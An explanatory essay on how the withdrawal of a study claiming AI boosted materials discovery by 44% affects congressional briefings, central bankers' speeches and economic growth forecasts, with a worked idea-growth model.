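The withdrawal most weakened the evidence that AI can produce large gains across a whole research laboratory, from the first idea to the prototype, and that the best scientists gain far more from it than their colleagues.

A briefing for the US Congress shows how an organisation can adjust to losing the second claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) originally summarised three studies in which some staff got an AI tool before others. Less experienced software developers and customer service agents gained more than their colleagues, but in Toner-Rodgers's paper, scientists who were already productive gained more. The briefing attributed the disagreement to differences between the tools.

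The Congressional Research Service dropped the paper from a new version of its report dated 16 May 2025, the day of MIT's statement, and quoted the warning not to rely on it. The two remaining studies agree, but neither included scientists, so they don't show that AI helps the weakest scientists most. The agency still writes that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect most. This is true even though the results no longer conflict as they did in March, because the two studies cover only two occupations.

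### Recent evidence on AI and output

Researchers have studied AI at work in many more settings since 2024. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that randomised trials, natural experiments and surveys now cover customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing, education and the results of whole firms. The list does not include laboratory research, though Rinehart did not present it as complete.

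The customer service study, by Li, Brynjolfsson and Raymond, suggests why the pattern might differ in a laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company trained its AI assistant on its best agents' conversations. Newer agents could then copy what the best ones already knew, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with six months' experience who didn't. The newer agents continued to do better when the assistant was unavailable, so they had evidently learned from it. A tool that proposes new materials has no expert's answer to pass on, and somebody still has to judge which proposals are good. It is therefore still plausible, as it was before the withdrawal, that skilled scientists would gain most.

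The study of developers by Cui and colleagues covered thousands of people at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Those with early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, completed more tasks than their peers. Only 60% to 70% of those with early access tried the tool, so the effect of using it would be larger than the measured effect of offering it. The manufacturer is anonymous, as Toner-Rodgers's company was, but Microsoft and Accenture are named, so the results do not depend on a single hidden source.

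Cui and colleagues counted coding tasks, which are a step toward finished software. Somebody still has to test the code and decide what to ship, and faster coding does not necessarily speed up either job. A study of AI in research should likewise count finished results as well as early ones, because a laboratory could generate far more candidate materials and still produce few extra products if testing is the bottleneck.

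The evidence that AI contributes to scientific discoveries is better than the evidence on how much it speeds up the average scientist. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told business economists in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that companies and scientists were already using AI in research and that it was yielding discoveries in medicines and materials. He said AI tools had halved the time needed for one software project at the central bank to update hundreds of databases, but he gave no comparable figure for laboratories.

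### Discoveries that others can check

A discovery can be easier for outsiders to trust than a productivity estimate. Suppose an AI company gave its model 1,000 open math problems and published proofs for the 100 it solved, with code that lets a computer check every step.

Mathematicians could use these proofs without trusting the company. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they found it, and a reader who doubts a step can work through it or run the code. Nobody outside the unnamed company could check Toner-Rodgers's 44% in this way. That figure came from comparing two groups of scientists, so its accuracy depended on the records of who had the tool, when they got it and what each of them produced.

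Publishing the new materials would have let other laboratories confirm that they were real, but it would not have shown how many discoveries the scientists would have made without AI.

For this reason, the 100 proofs would be strong evidence of what AI can do but weak evidence of its average effect on researchers. They would show that one model solved 10% of the problems on a particular list. Mathematicians also spend time choosing problems and understanding other people's results, and the 10% figure would not compare mathematicians who had the model with those who did not.

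A randomised rollout among mathematicians could measure the average effect if the researchers counted everyone's results, including those of people who proved nothing. It would also require less trust than a study of a private laboratory, because outsiders could check every proof. They would mainly have to trust that the records of who had access to the model were accurate and that the count was complete. But proofs differ enormously in importance, and a simple count would give a minor lemma the same weight as the proof of a famous conjecture.

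### How officials used the paper

Withdrawing a study changes a growth forecast only if the forecaster used a number from it in the calculation, not if a public official just mentioned the study as an example.

Dugan and Lahart report that someone cited the paper in congressional testimony in November 2024. They do not name the witness or the hearing, and their account does not suggest that the witness based a forecast on the paper. The Congressional Research Service used the 44% figure to describe one workplace, and its briefing contained no forecast.

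In *The transformative power of AI*, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde (2025) told a conference in April 2025 that early studies had found the largest benefits among less skilled workers, but that newer research on complex tasks suggested the opposite. Her examples were Toner-Rodgers's study of scientists, a study of people running businesses and a study of investing. She warned that inequality in the labour market would probably grow.

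Lagarde also gave two estimates of extra productivity growth, 0.3 percentage points a year for the euro area and a more optimistic 1.5 points. She took the lower figure from a 2024 paper by the economist Antonin Bergeaud and the higher one from a 2023 report by Goldman Sachs. Neither estimate depends on the Toner-Rodgers paper. Her warning about inequality loses some support, because only two of the three studies supporting it remain and neither is about science. In July 2026 the bank's website still carried the speech without a correction.

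In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025) made even lighter use of the paper. He described two hypothetical futures and stressed that they were not predictions. In the more dramatic one, AI transforms materials science by discovering programmable materials and self-repairing substances. Barr cited Toner-Rodgers's paper among four works in the footnote to that sentence, but used none of its numbers. The citation was still there in December 2025. When he returned to AI in research a year later, he cited a 2025 paper by Baily and colleagues instead.

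Of these officials' documents, only the congressional briefing is known to have been corrected. Its correction was the most useful kind because readers could see what had been removed and why. In the uncorrected speeches, the footnotes matter more than the arithmetic, because a student or speechwriter may copy them without looking up the paper's history.

### What growth forecasts used instead

In a March 2026 speech, the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, explained that research matters so much in these forecasts because, if AI makes innovation more productive, it can change how fast an economy's capacity grows as well as raise the level of that capacity (ECB, 2026). He also noted the "extraordinary dispersion" of economists' estimates.

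*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. They range from Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to a model from the research group Epoch AI in which the world economy grows by 30% a year. None of the assumptions Cunningham lists comes from Toner-Rodgers.

Acemoglu published his estimate in April 2024, months before written versions of the paper began to circulate. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years:

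0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

That is 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumed average savings of 27% in labour costs on each automated task. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, he estimated that total factor productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has no term for scientists making more discoveries, so it could not have included a 44% rise in discoveries.

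Several later forecasters adapted this method. Bergeaud applied it to the euro area, and economists at the International Monetary Fund applied it to Europe, keeping the 23% and the 27%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise output by 1.5% by 2035, and warned that its analysis left out new products. Such forecasts could be too low if AI greatly speeds up research, but the withdrawn paper is no longer a reason to think so.

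In May 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek did allow for faster innovation in their growth estimates. They assumed that AI would make people who work with information 30% more productive and that such work made up 60% of the economy, which gives a one-off gain of 18%. In their most optimistic case, they also added one percentage point to annual growth for extra innovation. A trustworthy experiment in a research laboratory would have helped economists judge that extra point. They chose that figure well over a year before the Toner-Rodgers paper appeared, so the withdrawal leaves it as uncertain as it was.

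No major forecast in Cunningham's catalogue appears to have used the 44% as an input. The catalogue is a draft and summarises other people's work, so a forecaster could still have relied on the paper without listing it among the main assumptions. But that is unlikely for nine of the 14 forecasts, because eight are dated before November 2024, when the paper appeared, and one came out after the summer of 2025, when the warning was already public.

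This is slightly at odds with the statement MIT published from Acemoglu and Autor, who were concerned that the paper was affecting "projections" about AI and science. They gave no example, and may have meant unpublished work or the looser expectations people form from talks and articles. Their warning also came early. Only four forecasts in the catalogue date from the months between the paper's circulation and MIT's statement, and economists can take longer than that to build a new result into a model.

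### From one laboratory to the whole economy

Even a sound estimate from one company would have left forecasters with a difficult step. A simple model of economic growth shows how much depends on it. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not a forecast. Let the growth rate of ideas be

g = θR^λA^(−β)

Here θ is research productivity, R is research effort and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, given that added researchers may duplicate others' work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Suppose that β = 3 and that research effort grows just fast enough to keep ideas growing at 1% a year without AI.

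Now let AI raise θ by 44% everywhere and for good. Growth jumps at once from 1% to 1.44% a year. The stock of ideas then grows faster than it would have done, which makes the next ideas harder to find, and growth gradually slips back towards 1%. The stock stays permanently above its old path. In the long run the rise in A^β has to offset the rise in θ, so A ends up higher by a factor of

1.44^(1/3) ≈ 1.13

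or about 13%. Most of this gain takes decades to arrive. After ten years, the usual horizon for the forecasts above, the stock of ideas would be only about 3.7% higher than without AI.

Suppose instead that the tool works only in the kind of research that Toner-Rodgers described, and that this makes up 5% of all research. If productivity in the rest doesn't change, average research productivity rises by 0.05 × 44%, or 2.2%. Growth rises from 1% to about 1.02% a year. The stock of ideas is then about 0.2% larger after ten years than it would have been without the tool, and about 0.7% larger in the long run.

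The average effect across all research is the size of the effect multiplied by the share of research it reaches, so a forecaster who is off by half on either one is off by half on the average. Using the paper's 17% rise in prototypes instead of its 44% rise in materials would cut the long-run gain from 13% to about 5%, if the tool reached all research. Assuming that the tool reached only 5% of research would reduce the gain much more, and even a carefully run experiment inside one company could not have measured that share.
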